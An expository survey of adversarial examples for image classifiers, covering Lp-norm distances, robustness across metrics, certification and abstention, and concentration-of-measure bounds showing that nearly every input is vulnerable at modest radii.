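An 8-bit image discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier therefore has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that, yet even a linear classifier may respond strongly. If every coordinate may change by up to ε, the largest possible change in the score comes from δ = ε sign(w), and it equals

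ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average absolute weight. The L-infinity size of this perturbation is ε whatever the number of pixels, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. With an average weight of 0.01 and changes of one grey level, the score of a 784-pixel digit moves by 0.03, while that of a 224 × 224 colour image moves by 5.9.

If the changes have random signs instead, their effects mostly cancel. With equal weights, the typical effect is εm√n, which for the colour image is 388 times smaller than the worst case. This helps explain why the random noise in the 2013 experiments did so little damage.

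Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, for which ε sign(w) is exactly the worst perturbation in the L-infinity ball. At ε = 0.25, this perturbation raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they replaced the sign of w with the sign of the loss gradient. One such step at ε = 0.25 made a network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST digits.

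From this they concluded that deep networks are too close to linear to resist adversarial perturbations. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since a strongly curved function also changes along its gradient. A perturbation of 0.25 also isn't tiny, since it changes every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. They defend this size by pointing out that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank and that people still read the digits easily.

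The argument also needs the unperturbed score to grow more slowly than n. If doubling the number of pixels also doubles the score, the L-infinity distance to the boundary stays the same. In high dimensions, a linear classifier is therefore vulnerable only when its unperturbed scores grow more slowly than ε‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues also use this formula for adversarial training. For a label y of +1 or −1, the worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so one can train a linear model on the reduced margin without searching for perturbations. Training this way resembles adding the usual penalty on large weights, except that the effect shrinks for images the model classifies confidently.

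### One pixel value against total brightness

Two simple classifiers show how much the choice of metric matters. Their inputs are 224 × 224 colour images whose d = 150,528 values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. Classifier A outputs 1 if one particular colour value is at least 0.5. Classifier B outputs 1 if the sum of all the values is at least its mean, 75,264. Random images have no true labels, so an adversarial example here is any perturbed image whose prediction differs from the original's.

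A's weight vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the distance to the boundary is |x₁ − 0.5| in L1, L2 and L-infinity. This distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. In L0 the distance is always 1, because changing x₁ alone is enough to cross the boundary.

For B, every weight is 1. The variance of a uniform value is 1/12, so the total has variance 150,528/12 = 12,544 and standard deviation 112. The total is very nearly normally distributed, so its average distance from the mean is 112 × √(2/π) ≈ 89.4. This is the average score that a perturbation has to cancel, and dividing it by the dual norm gives each average distance:

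- In L2, the dual norm is √150,528 ≈ 388, and 89.4/388 ≈ 0.23.
- In L-infinity, the dual norm is 150,528, and 89.4/150,528 ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a grey level.
- In L1, the dual norm is 1, so the distance is 89.4.

To lower the total with the fewest changes, an attacker sets the highest values to 0. In an image this large, the several hundred highest values are all above 0.99, so each change lowers the total by almost 1. B's L0 distance is therefore the score rounded up to a whole number, about 90 on average with a median of 76. Fewer than 1% of images need only one change. If L0 counts pixels instead of colour values, the average falls to roughly 30, because changing a pixel with three high values can lower the total by nearly 3.

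| Average distance to a changed prediction | A, one value | B, total brightness |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (colour values) | 1 | about 90 |
| L1 | 0.25 | 89.4 |
| L2 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| L-infinity | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| Images vulnerable at L-infinity radius 8/255 | 6.3% | practically all |

For A, the last row is the chance that x₁ lies within 8/255 of 0.5, which is 16/255. For B, changing every value by 8/255 moves the total by about 4,700, or slightly less because values can't go below 0 or above 1. That is still more than 41 standard deviations, enough to change B's prediction on almost every random image. B remains vulnerable when values can change only by whole grey levels, because changing some 23,000 of them by one level each moves the total by about 90.

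A is more robust than B in L-infinity, B is more robust in L0 and L1, and the two are about equally robust in L2. A relies on one value, so a single large change easily fools it, while B relies on all the values and can be fooled by a slight change to each of them.

The size of B's disadvantage depends on using random images, whose average brightness is nearly always very close to 0.5. Photographs vary much more. For a photograph with an average brightness of 0.4, the L-infinity distance to B's boundary is 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, so a perturbation of at most 8/255 can't change B's prediction. The linear argument is much weaker for such a photograph because the score also grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

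### The same networks in three metrics

Carlini and Wagner searched separately for the nearest adversarial example in L0, L2 and L-infinity. These are the average distances they found in 2016 for undefended networks. The easier figure is for the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and the harder figure is for a wrong label chosen at random. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

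| Data | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest label | 8.5 | 1.36 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, random label | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest label | 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, random label | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet, easiest label | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random label | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |

With the easiest target label, the ImageNet network is the most fragile of the three in L-infinity, where changing each pixel by at most about one grey level is enough to change its prediction. It is the least fragile by number of pixels changed, but the 48 pixels it takes are only 0.05% of a 299 × 299 image (89,401 pixels), compared with 0.6% for CIFAR-10 and 1.1% for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing the models directly. The comparison also makes the smaller networks look slightly more fragile than they are, because an MNIST or CIFAR-10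 image that the network already mislabels needs no change, while on ImageNet they used only images that the network labelled correctly.

Like the 2013 distances, these are upper limits on the true minimum, and how tight they are depends on the search. On MNIST, an earlier attack called JSMA changed an average of 17 or 20 pixels, depending on the version, to reach the easiest label, compared with 8.5 here. Measuring L0 robustness with JSMA would therefore have overstated it by a factor of two.

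### Whether robustness carries over between metrics

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 published robust networks in all four metrics, 22 of them trained only against L-infinity perturbations. The table gives the robust accuracy of six of their CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 test images, estimated using their attacks. For L0, it instead gives each network's rank among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, based on robust accuracy over the whole range of radii.

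| Trained against | L0 rank | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L-infinity, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (best in that metric) | 13 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| L-infinity, ResNet-18 | 19 | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2, ResNet-18 | 5 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 3 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 2 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| L0 | 1 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

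Robustness to L-infinity perturbations carries over quite well to L2 at radius 0.5 but hardly at all to L1. This fits the shapes of the balls. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread over the image, changes each value by only two or three grey levels, well within the 8 levels allowed in L-infinity training at 8/255. An L1 budget of 12 can change a dozen values completely, which that training never includes. The network trained against L0 perturbations ranks first in L0 but has no robust accuracy in L-infinity.

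The networks differ in size and training data as well as in metric, so the fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 networks, which share an architecture and come from the same earlier paper. The one trained against L2 scored 13 percentage points lower in L-infinity than the one trained against L-infinity, but 39 points higher in L1. L2 therefore looks like the better choice for anyone unsure which perturbations to expect, though one pair of networks is weak evidence.

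However, networks trained in the same metric can differ widely in their robustness in other metrics. All ten ImageNet networks were trained in L-infinity. Two of them have nearly the same robust accuracy in that metric at radius 4/255, 45.3% and 46.1%, but in L1 at radius 40 one scores 8.1% and the other 36.1%. In L2 at radius 3, they score 4.8% and 25.6%. Scionis and colleagues conclude that a high rank in one norm does not imply a high rank in the others, and their data support that well.

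One response is to train against several balls at once. Success is usually measured by union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly throughout the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls. A network's union accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy in any single ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 at radii of 12, 0.5 and 0.03, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. Each iteration of its attack computed a step in each of the three metrics and kept the most damaging one.

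That 47.0% probably overstated the robustness. The "together" row in the table is for a network by Maini and colleagues, who wrote the 2019 paper. Its accuracy in L1 alone, at the same radius of 12, is 40.3%, and its union accuracy can't be higher than that. Stronger attacks seem to account for most of the difference.

By 2026 the figures were somewhat better, but they depended heavily on the radii. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, trained a ResNet-18 that reached 59.9% union accuracy with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, an L2 radius of 0.5 and an L1 radius of 12. With radii of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, their method reached 37.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.1% to 74.9%. Union accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of accuracy in the hardest single metric, which was L1 at the smaller radii and L2 at the larger ones, so almost every image that withstood attack in that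 metric also withstood it in the other two.

Union accuracy is lower on data with more classes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to one or more of several specialised sub-networks. It reached 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52%. A network can be protected against perturbations measured in several metrics at once, but this protection remains much weaker than protection against perturbations measured in one.

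### Do these distances match what people see?

People who work on adversarial examples usually want the changed image to look the same to a person, and all four distances are poor measures of that. An image can be far from the original and still look the same. For example, hardly anyone would notice if a photograph of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, were shifted sideways by one pixel. But the shift turns every black value white and every white value black, so the new image is as far from the old one as it can be in every metric: 3,072 in L0 and L1, 55.4 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity.

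Images can also be close under one of these distances and still look different. Carlini and Wagner found that L0 changes to MNIST digits were visible even though they altered few pixels, while most L2 changes were not visible. Sharif and colleagues ran online user studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that images within the distances then in use did not always look alike to people. Zhang and Evans (2018) cite this work in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* for the point that these distances do not adequately measure perceptual similarity. Closeness in these metrics is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look the same.

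Choosing another value of p changes how the perturbation looks but doesn't solve this problem. Duhme and colleagues attacked networks with values of p from 1 to 2, each time setting the radius so that accuracy fell to a third of its usual level. They then measured how smooth each perturbation was and how sparse, meaning how concentrated it was in a few pixels. Values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance, so neither L1 nor L2 was ideal. They didn't ask anyone to look at the images, and sparsity and smoothness only indirectly indicate what a person would notice.

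Other researchers propose replacing pixel distances with perceptual metrics. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. LPIPS, a learned metric, passes both images through a trained network and measures how much its internal responses differ, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Duhme and colleagues mention attacks that search a ball defined by such a learned distance. They also mention DAASH, a newer framework that combines ordinary norm-based attacks with SSIM and LPIPS to make the result look more natural.

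It is less clear that these metrics describe human vision well enough to define vulnerability. In a behavioural study, Sen and colleagues found that no Lp norm matched people's judgements, and neither did structural similarity or distances between a network's internal features. Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to using a network's features. If two images look identical to a person but a network represents them as different classes, distances within that network cannot reliably measure how similar they look, so a learned metric can have adversarial examples of its own.

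The main argument for the norms is that anyone can compute them and get the same answer. Zhang and Evans point out that "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously, and they treat L-infinity as a simplified problem whose solutions may later extend to realistic ones. Zhao accepts that neither L2 nor L-infinity models perception perfectly but values both for being mathematically explicit. The norms are also easy to work with. Checking that an image lies within 8/255 of another takes one subtraction per value, and the dual-norm formula and most proofs about balls rely on the balls' simple shapes. Proving that a ball under a learned metric contains no adversarial examples would require reasoning about the metric's network as well as the classifier.

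This defence supports claims of vulnerability better than claims of robustness. Carlini and Wagner could change the label of an ImageNet photograph by altering only the lowest bit of its colour values, a change nobody can see, so no theory of vision is needed to conclude that the network failed. A proof that the same small ball contains no adversarial examples would not cover the photograph shifted one pixel to the left.

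## Why every input is vulnerable when the radius is unlimited

In all of these metrics, any two images are a finite distance apart, so a large enough ball around one image contains every other image. If a classifier gives different labels to different images, some image in that ball has a different label from the one at the centre. Therefore, with no limit on the radius, every input is vulnerable, however good the classifier is.

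Suppose h gives different labels to two inputs, a and b, and let x be any input. Since h(x) can't equal both h(a) and h(b), at least one of a and b has a different label from x and can serve as the required x′. For example, if a network labels one photograph "panda" and another "bus", the bus photograph is an adversarial example for every image that the network labels "panda", and the panda photograph is one for every other image.

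The same proof works for the corrupted-instance definition if c(x) replaces h(x). Under the error-region definition, if h mislabels even one input e, then any input is vulnerable once its ball is large enough to contain e. Under the hybrid definition, the risk can stay low at any radius.

An adversarial example with a particular label, such as "ostrich", exists only if the classifier h gives that label to some input. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, argue that a sufficiently smooth loss guarantees an adversarial example, though not a nearby one. But they show only that the search has a best solution, and that solution can't have the chosen label if h never outputs it. They also point out that people would start to mislabel an image after enough random changes, so vulnerability at an unlimited radius doesn't distinguish networks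 from people.

The risk never falls as the radius grows. If r is smaller than s, the ball of radius r lies inside the ball of radius s, so an adversarial example in the smaller ball is also in the larger one. This holds for every definition under which a single bad point is enough. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* to catch faulty attacks. But the share of points in the ball that are bad can fall. For the AND of ten bits and an input with a single 0, it falls from 1/11 at radius 1 to 1/56 at radius 2.

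### How large the radius has to be

The prediction-change risk is certain to be 1 once the radius equals the largest distance between any two inputs. The inputs farthest apart in the cube [0,1]^d are opposite corners, such as the all-black and all-white images. They differ by 1 in each of the d coordinates, so this radius is d in L0, √d in L2 and 1 in L-infinity.

| Images | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
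|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 1 |

No smaller radius makes every input vulnerable for every classifier. For example, a linear classifier could output 1 only when the pixel values add up to at least d, which happens only for the all-white image. The all-black image would then have to turn completely white to change the prediction. Most classifiers have much closer adversarial examples. For the AND of ten bits, the risk reaches 1 at radius 10, however long the string is.

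An image's minimal distance is at most its distance to any other image with a different prediction. Carlini and colleagues report that on MNIST the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different numeral is less than 9, about a third of the 28 in the table. They conclude that nobody can truthfully claim a median robustness above that distance. This assumes that the classifier gives the two digits different labels, as any accurate classifier nearly always will.

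If h gives different labels to two images at distance D, at least one of them has an adversarial example within D/2. Their midpoint lies within D/2 of both images and has only one label, so its label must differ from that of at least one image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the equivalent result that two differently labelled inputs must be more than 2ε apart if both are robust at radius ε. Two digits at distance 9 with different predictions therefore can't both be robust at radius 4.5.

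### The grey image in every ball

Under the L-infinity norm, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so changing it to 0.5 moves it by at most 0.5.

The classifier has to give this grey image some label, say "frog". Under the corrupted-instance definition, the grey image is then an adversarial example for every image whose true label isn't "frog". If the test set has ten equally common classes, 90% of its images are vulnerable and robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With 1,000 equally common classes, the limit is 0.1%. These limits match the accuracy of random guessing, as Carlini and colleagues observe, and no training method or architecture can raise them.

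Stored images need a slightly larger radius, because halfway between 0 and 255 is 127.5, which isn't a whole grey level. Level 128 is 128 levels from black and 127 from white, so a radius of 128/255, or 0.502, is enough. The equivalent radius in L2 is √d/2, which is 14 for MNIST, 27.7 for CIFAR-10 and 194 for 224 × 224 colour images. The grey image is of little use in L0, because nearly every value in a typical photograph would have to change to reach it.

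How robust a classifier can be at a large radius depends on the definition. At radius 0.5, any image can be turned into a uniform grey one, which the classifier labels "frog". Under prediction change, every image with a different original prediction is therefore vulnerable, and only those already labelled "frog" may still be robust. This limit doesn't apply under the error-region definition, because a grey image has no obvious correct label and so "frog" is hardly a mistake. The corrupted-instance definition still requires the answer "cat" for a cat photo after the cat has completely disappeared. A definition that allows unlimited changes therefore has to compare the prediction with the changed input's own true label.

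### Every positive radius fails somewhere

The result about unlimited radii is easy to confuse with one about very small radii. With "fails" meaning that the ball contains a prediction change, the two are:

For every input, some radius fails: ∀x ∃r ∃x′ ∈ B_r(x): h(x′) ≠ h(x)

For every positive radius, some input fails: ∀r > 0 ∃x ∃x′ ∈ B_r(x): h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The radius in the top line may be very large and may differ between inputs. In the bottom line, it may be arbitrarily small, but the input may be one that nobody would classify.

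Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that for any radius r > 0, a classifier with real-valued inputs that predicts at least two labels has vulnerable inputs. The argument amounts to dividing the straight line between two inputs with different labels into equal steps no longer than r. The label must change between the two ends of at least one step. Those ends are within r of each other, so both are vulnerable at radius r. In L-infinity, at most 32 steps of 8/255 lead from any image to any other. In L2, 111 steps of 0.5 are always enough for CIFAR-10.

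If a network gives two inputs different labels, some input on the line segment between them is vulnerable at every positive radius. We can find it by cutting the segment in half, keeping a half whose ends have different labels, and repeating indefinitely. The ends converge to a single point z. At each stage, at least one end has a different label from z, so there are inputs with a different label arbitrarily close to z. This means z lies on the decision boundary.

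In their simplest example, they trained a linear classifier with one real-valued feature on five points, with label 0 at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 and label 1 at 0.7 and 1. The learned label changes at about 0.6946. At radius 0.005, none of the training points is vulnerable, because the nearest, 0.7, is 0.0054 from this boundary. But every input between 0.6896 and 0.6996 is vulnerable at that radius, and 0.6946 is vulnerable at any radius. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prediction-change risk is 1% at radius 0.005, 60% at radius 0.3 and 100% at radius 0.6946, which is the distance from the boundary to the farthest input, 0.

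### Whether certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" and that any result showing a network to be robust must be wrong. They mainly criticize testing robustness at inputs sampled from a dataset, which will almost never include a point on the boundary.

The conclusion holds for global robustness, which requires the prediction to stay the same within one fixed radius of every possible input. Leino and colleagues had already noted that only a degenerate model could satisfy this requirement. Local robustness requires the prediction to stay the same only within the ball around one specified input, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most verification work considers only this property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification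 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a typical task in the annual competition, which Izza and Marques-Silva criticise, specifies one network, one image and one radius. A proof that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball around a given 7 remains correct even if some other input lies on the decision boundary.

Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition of certified robustness from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The definition requires that for any input one can easily guarantee a constant prediction within "some set" around it. Izza and Marques-Silva interpret this as requiring the same radius everywhere, but the wording also allows the radius to depend on the input, as it does in Cohen and colleagues' method. That method labels an input by the most common prediction on noisy copies of it, and the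 guaranteed radius shrinks to zero as the two leading labels approach a tie. If the radius can vary, the walk from a to b shows only that some inputs have very small guaranteed radii, and the definition fails only for inputs exactly on the boundary.

Katz and colleagues (2017) say in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a point deep inside a label's region should have high robustness, but that even a tiny guaranteed radius may be acceptable near the border between two labels. If someone gradually blends a photograph of a panda into one of a bus, the label has to change somewhere. Very near that point, the label can even depend on which program runs the network, because programs round its calculations differently. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in the outputs earns full points but can't overturn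 another tool's proof.

The walk also passes through images that are not photographs, such as the halfway image between a panda and a bus, which looks like a double exposure. If any two images with different labels in a finite dataset are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset is robust at radius ε around every image in it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a classifier.

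Izza and Marques-Silva reply that a dataset covers a negligible fraction of the input space, and that unlikely inputs remain possible. This is a fair objection to calling a whole network "certified" because it passed on a test set. Carlini and colleagues similarly complain that proofs about specific examples don't cover new ones, which are what users care about. But certification can still be useful, and "futile" is much too strong a word for it, because one can run the procedure on each new input as it arrives.

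### Refusing to answer near the boundary

A classifier can also decline to answer near a boundary. Leino and colleagues add an output, ⊥, which means the classifier gives no label. They call a classifier globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, both get the same label or at least one gets ⊥. A walk from "panda" to "bus" in steps of at most ε must then pass through a band of ⊥.

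To build such a classifier, they first find a number K_i for each label i, an upper limit on how fast its score can change per unit of distance. If j is the label with the highest score, they compute

y_⊥ = the largest of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all other labels i

where y_i is the score for label i. Within distance ε, the score for j can fall by at most K_jε and a rival's score can rise by at most K_iε. If y_j is still above y_⊥, no rival can overtake it and the classifier answers j. Otherwise it answers ⊥. This guarantees local robustness at radius ε around every input that receives a real label.

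Running this test at ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. The midpoint of two inputs at distance ε lies in both balls of radius ε/2. If neither input gets ⊥, the midpoint must have the same label as each of them, so the two inputs have the same label.

The limits K_i come from multiplying the layers' stretch limits, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. Leino and colleagues penalise ⊥ during training, which tends to keep the K_i small enough to be useful. On MNIST, at an L2 radius of 1.58, their network correctly labelled 63% of test digits without abstaining, the best result at the time. It mislabelled or abstained on the other 37%.

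*Beyond Robustness* (2021) shows that any classifier can be made globally robust by keeping its answers where it is provably stable and outputting ⊥ (abstaining) everywhere else. A classifier that always outputs ⊥ is also globally robust, so a robustness claim should specify how often the classifier answers correctly. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes the same trade-off for a method that is provably robust only because it can abstain. Making the method more cautious protects it better against adversarial examples but makes it answer "don't know" on ordinary inputs.

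Other methods abstain without a proof. *Playing it Safe* (2019) runs an attack on each incoming input and abstains if the boundary seems too close, but the attack may miss a nearby boundary. Liang and Samavi have 50 networks vote and abstain when the top two labels' vote counts do not differ significantly. If all the votes go to two labels, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 33 votes for the winner.

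The theorem still holds when a classifier can abstain. If abstention (⊥) counts as another label, the classifier still gives more than one label, and the same walk leads to a change at every positive radius. The change is now from an answer to a refusal, which helps a lot if a person examines the refused cases, but much less for a driverless car that has to act immediately.

One definition of robustness uses the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. If the confidence at x is above a threshold τ, every input within ε must have the same label as x. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call this earlier definition asymmetric and propose a symmetric version, which compares two inputs only if the confidence is above τ at both. With τ = 80%, a small change that turns "dog" with 95% confidence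 into "cat" with 60% violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one.

In the one-dimensional example, the label depends on the sign of x, and the confidence reaches 75% when x is at least ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from zero. The two high-confidence regions are therefore 2.20 apart, so the symmetric property holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because 1.1 and −0.4 have different labels and the confidence at 1.1 is just above 75%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would leave every label unchanged but reduce the gap to 0.022, so this kind of robustness depends on the scores as well as on h.

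Global properties of this kind are hard to verify after training because the proof has to cover every pair of nearby inputs. Athavale and colleagues' tool works on networks with up to 500 neurons in a layer, compared with 15 for the previous method. However, its inputs have at most 561 dimensions, far fewer than a CIFAR-10 photograph has. Building abstention into the network scales better. Leino and colleagues trained a large model this way on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, within hours.

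### Classifiers and inputs that escape

A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so its prediction-change risk is zero at every radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certification method could certify all of this classifier's predictions even though most are wrong. Under the corrupted-instance definition, its robust accuracy on ten balanced classes is 10% at every radius. That is very poor at radius 8/255, but at 0.5 no classifier can do better, because the grey image limits robust accuracy to 10%.

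Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call the constant classifier trivially robust to perturbations but completely vulnerable to the opposite attack, which changes what the image shows without changing the prediction. The error-region definition counts these failures, so when the radius is unlimited, only a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. A perfect image classifier would have to correctly label every possible pattern of static.

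Neither result applies to discrete inputs when the radius is smaller than the spacing between them, because the ball then contains only x. For 8-bit images, this happens below 1/255 in L1, L2 and L-infinity and below 1 in L0. When the radius equals the spacing, the walk argument applies again. In L0, changing one value at a time turns any image into any other in at most d steps. In L-infinity, moving all the differing values one grey level closer at each step takes at most 255 steps. If the two images have different labels, at least one step must change the label.

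Izza and Marques-Silva tested this on 13 networks whose weights and internal signals take only two values, eight for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. They used a solver to search two copies of each network for two nearby inputs with different labels. For every network, it found one pair that differed in a single value and another pair within one step of the input scale in L-infinity. Each search took between 0.13 and 158 seconds on a laptop. The step was 0.064 for CIFAR-10, about twice the usual 8/255, but 0.61 for MNIST, more than half the brightness range. The solver could choose any inputs, so they did not have to look like digits or photographs.

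## How small a radius can still reach almost every input

When inputs have many coordinates, a radius far below the largest possible distance can make almost every input vulnerable, for any classifier. This is because of how volume is distributed in high dimensions. Shrinking the radius of a solid ball by 1% removes only 3% of its volume in three dimensions (0.99³ ≈ 0.97), but more than 99% in 500 dimensions (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). Almost all of the 500-dimensional ball therefore lies just under its surface. If that ball were one of a classifier's labelled regions, nearly every input in it would be close to an input with a different label.

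### Majority votes on long bit strings

Strings of 10,000 random bits behave the same way. The number of 1s averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are 1. About 95% of all strings have between 4,900 and 5,100 1s, so roughly 100 flips, or 1% of the bits, are enough to change their prediction. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

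For strings of n bits, two standard deviations equal √n flips, which is 10% of the bits when n is 100 but only 0.1% when n is a million.

The majority vote is about as robust as any even split of the strings can be. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a result like the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area in the plane. For bit strings, the counterpart of the circle is the Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some number of flips of a given string. If a set expands to include every string one flip away, it ends up at least as large as a Hamming ball of the same initial size that expands the same way. The majority vote splits the strings along the edge of such a ball, since the strings with at most 5,000 1s are a Hamming ball around the string of all 0s. A classifier that copies the first bit also splits the strings in half, but flipping that one bit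 always changes its prediction.

As a consequence, almost every point in such a space lies close to any set with a noticeable share of the probability, even 1%. This is called concentration of measure.

### Starting from a 1% error rate

Diochnos and colleagues apply this to the set of strings that a classifier mislabels. If the ordinary error rate is μ, the number of flips that raises the error-region risk to μ′ is, for long strings, at most about

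r ≈ √n (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is −2.33 for 1%, 0 for 50% and 2.33 for 99%. A classifier that errs on 1% of strings therefore reaches a risk of 50% within about 1.17√n flips and 99% within about 2.34√n. For 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips. Diochnos and colleagues also prove slightly weaker limits, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold for strings of any length.

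The proof expands the error region one flip at a time. By the isoperimetric inequality, the region after each step is at least as large as a Hamming ball that also started with 1% of all strings and expanded by the same number of flips. The most robust arrangement is therefore to put all the errors in such a ball, for example on the strings with the fewest 1s. With 10,000 bits, those are the strings with fewer than about 4,884 1s. A typical string has 5,000, so it needs about 116 flips to become one of them.

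Better accuracy helps little. At an error rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −4.75, so 2.38√n flips still bring the risk to 50%. That is only twice the distance needed at an error rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. The result applies to every classifier except one that makes no errors.

These theorems take the classifier as given. Gourdeau and colleagues instead ask what an algorithm can learn from a number of random labelled examples that grows only polynomially with n. If the adversary's budget grows faster than log n, no such algorithm can guarantee a low error-region risk, even when the true label is a simple AND of some of the bits. With a budget of order log n, an algorithm can guarantee this for ANDs. The obstacle is missing information, since a learner that can ask for the true label of any string can identify the AND exactly.

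### How far an image is from another class

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a similar result for images, defining adversarial examples by a change of prediction. Their images have n × n pixels, each with h colour values of b bits, and every possible image counts equally. A class is the set of all images that the classifier gives the same label. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images, and at most one class can be larger than that.

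Their main theorem holds for every classifier, every interesting class and every c > 0. Fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the images in the class keep their label throughout the L_p ball of radius

(2 + c n√h)^(1/max(p, 1))

Setting 2e^(−2c²) = 0.01 gives c ≈ 1.63, the value needed to reach 99% of a class. For 224 × 224 colour images, n√h is 224 × √3 ≈ 388, so the L0 radius is 2 + 1.63 × 388 ≈ 634. This means that for 99% of the images in any interesting class, changing at most 634 of the 150,528 colour values (0.4%) can change the prediction. If L0 counts pixels instead, the same argument gives about 367 of 50,176.

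The proof uses a graph whose points are images, with an edge between any two images that differ in exactly one colour value. The number of steps between two images is then their L0 distance. For an interesting class C, let C′ be the images in C that are more than 634 steps from any image outside C. If C′ contained 1% of C, expanding it by 634 steps would make it more than 100 times as large, by an isoperimetric inequality for this kind of graph. The expanded set would then be larger than C, which is impossible because every image within 634 steps of C′ belongs to C, by the definition of C′. C′ must therefore contain less than 1% of C.

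The bound extends to other L_p metrics. An image at L0 distance 634 differs in 634 values, each by at most 1, so its L_p distance is at most 634^(1/p).

For L2 this gives 25, but a second theorem gives a much smaller radius when the pixel values have many levels. Its radius covers three steps, from the stored image to a random point in the small cube of real-valued images that round to it, then to a nearby point with another label, and then back to a stored image. For 99% of a class, the middle step is at most 3.26 long. The other two are each at most 388/2^b long at b bits per value, which is 1.52 at 8 bits, so the total is 3.26 + 2 × 1.52 ≈ 6.3. With unlimited bit depth, the first and third steps shrink to zero and a radius of 3.26 is enough, however many pixels the image has.

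Dai and Gifford show that the L0 bound has the right order of growth by analysing the classifier that compares an image's total brightness with the average. An exact calculation at 8 bits gives the total a standard deviation of about 112, and 99% of images lie within 2.58 standard deviations of the threshold. Changing the prediction for 99% of the darker class therefore requires changing about 290 values, so no bound that covers every classifier can be lower than that. Dai and Gifford's bound of 634 is about twice this minimum.

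| Metric | Reaches 99% of any interesting class | Reaches 99% of the darker class | Typical distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (colour values) | 634 | about 290 | about 150,000 |
| L1 | 634 | about 290 | about 50,000 |
| L2 | 6.3 | about 1.1 | 159 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.004 | about 1 |

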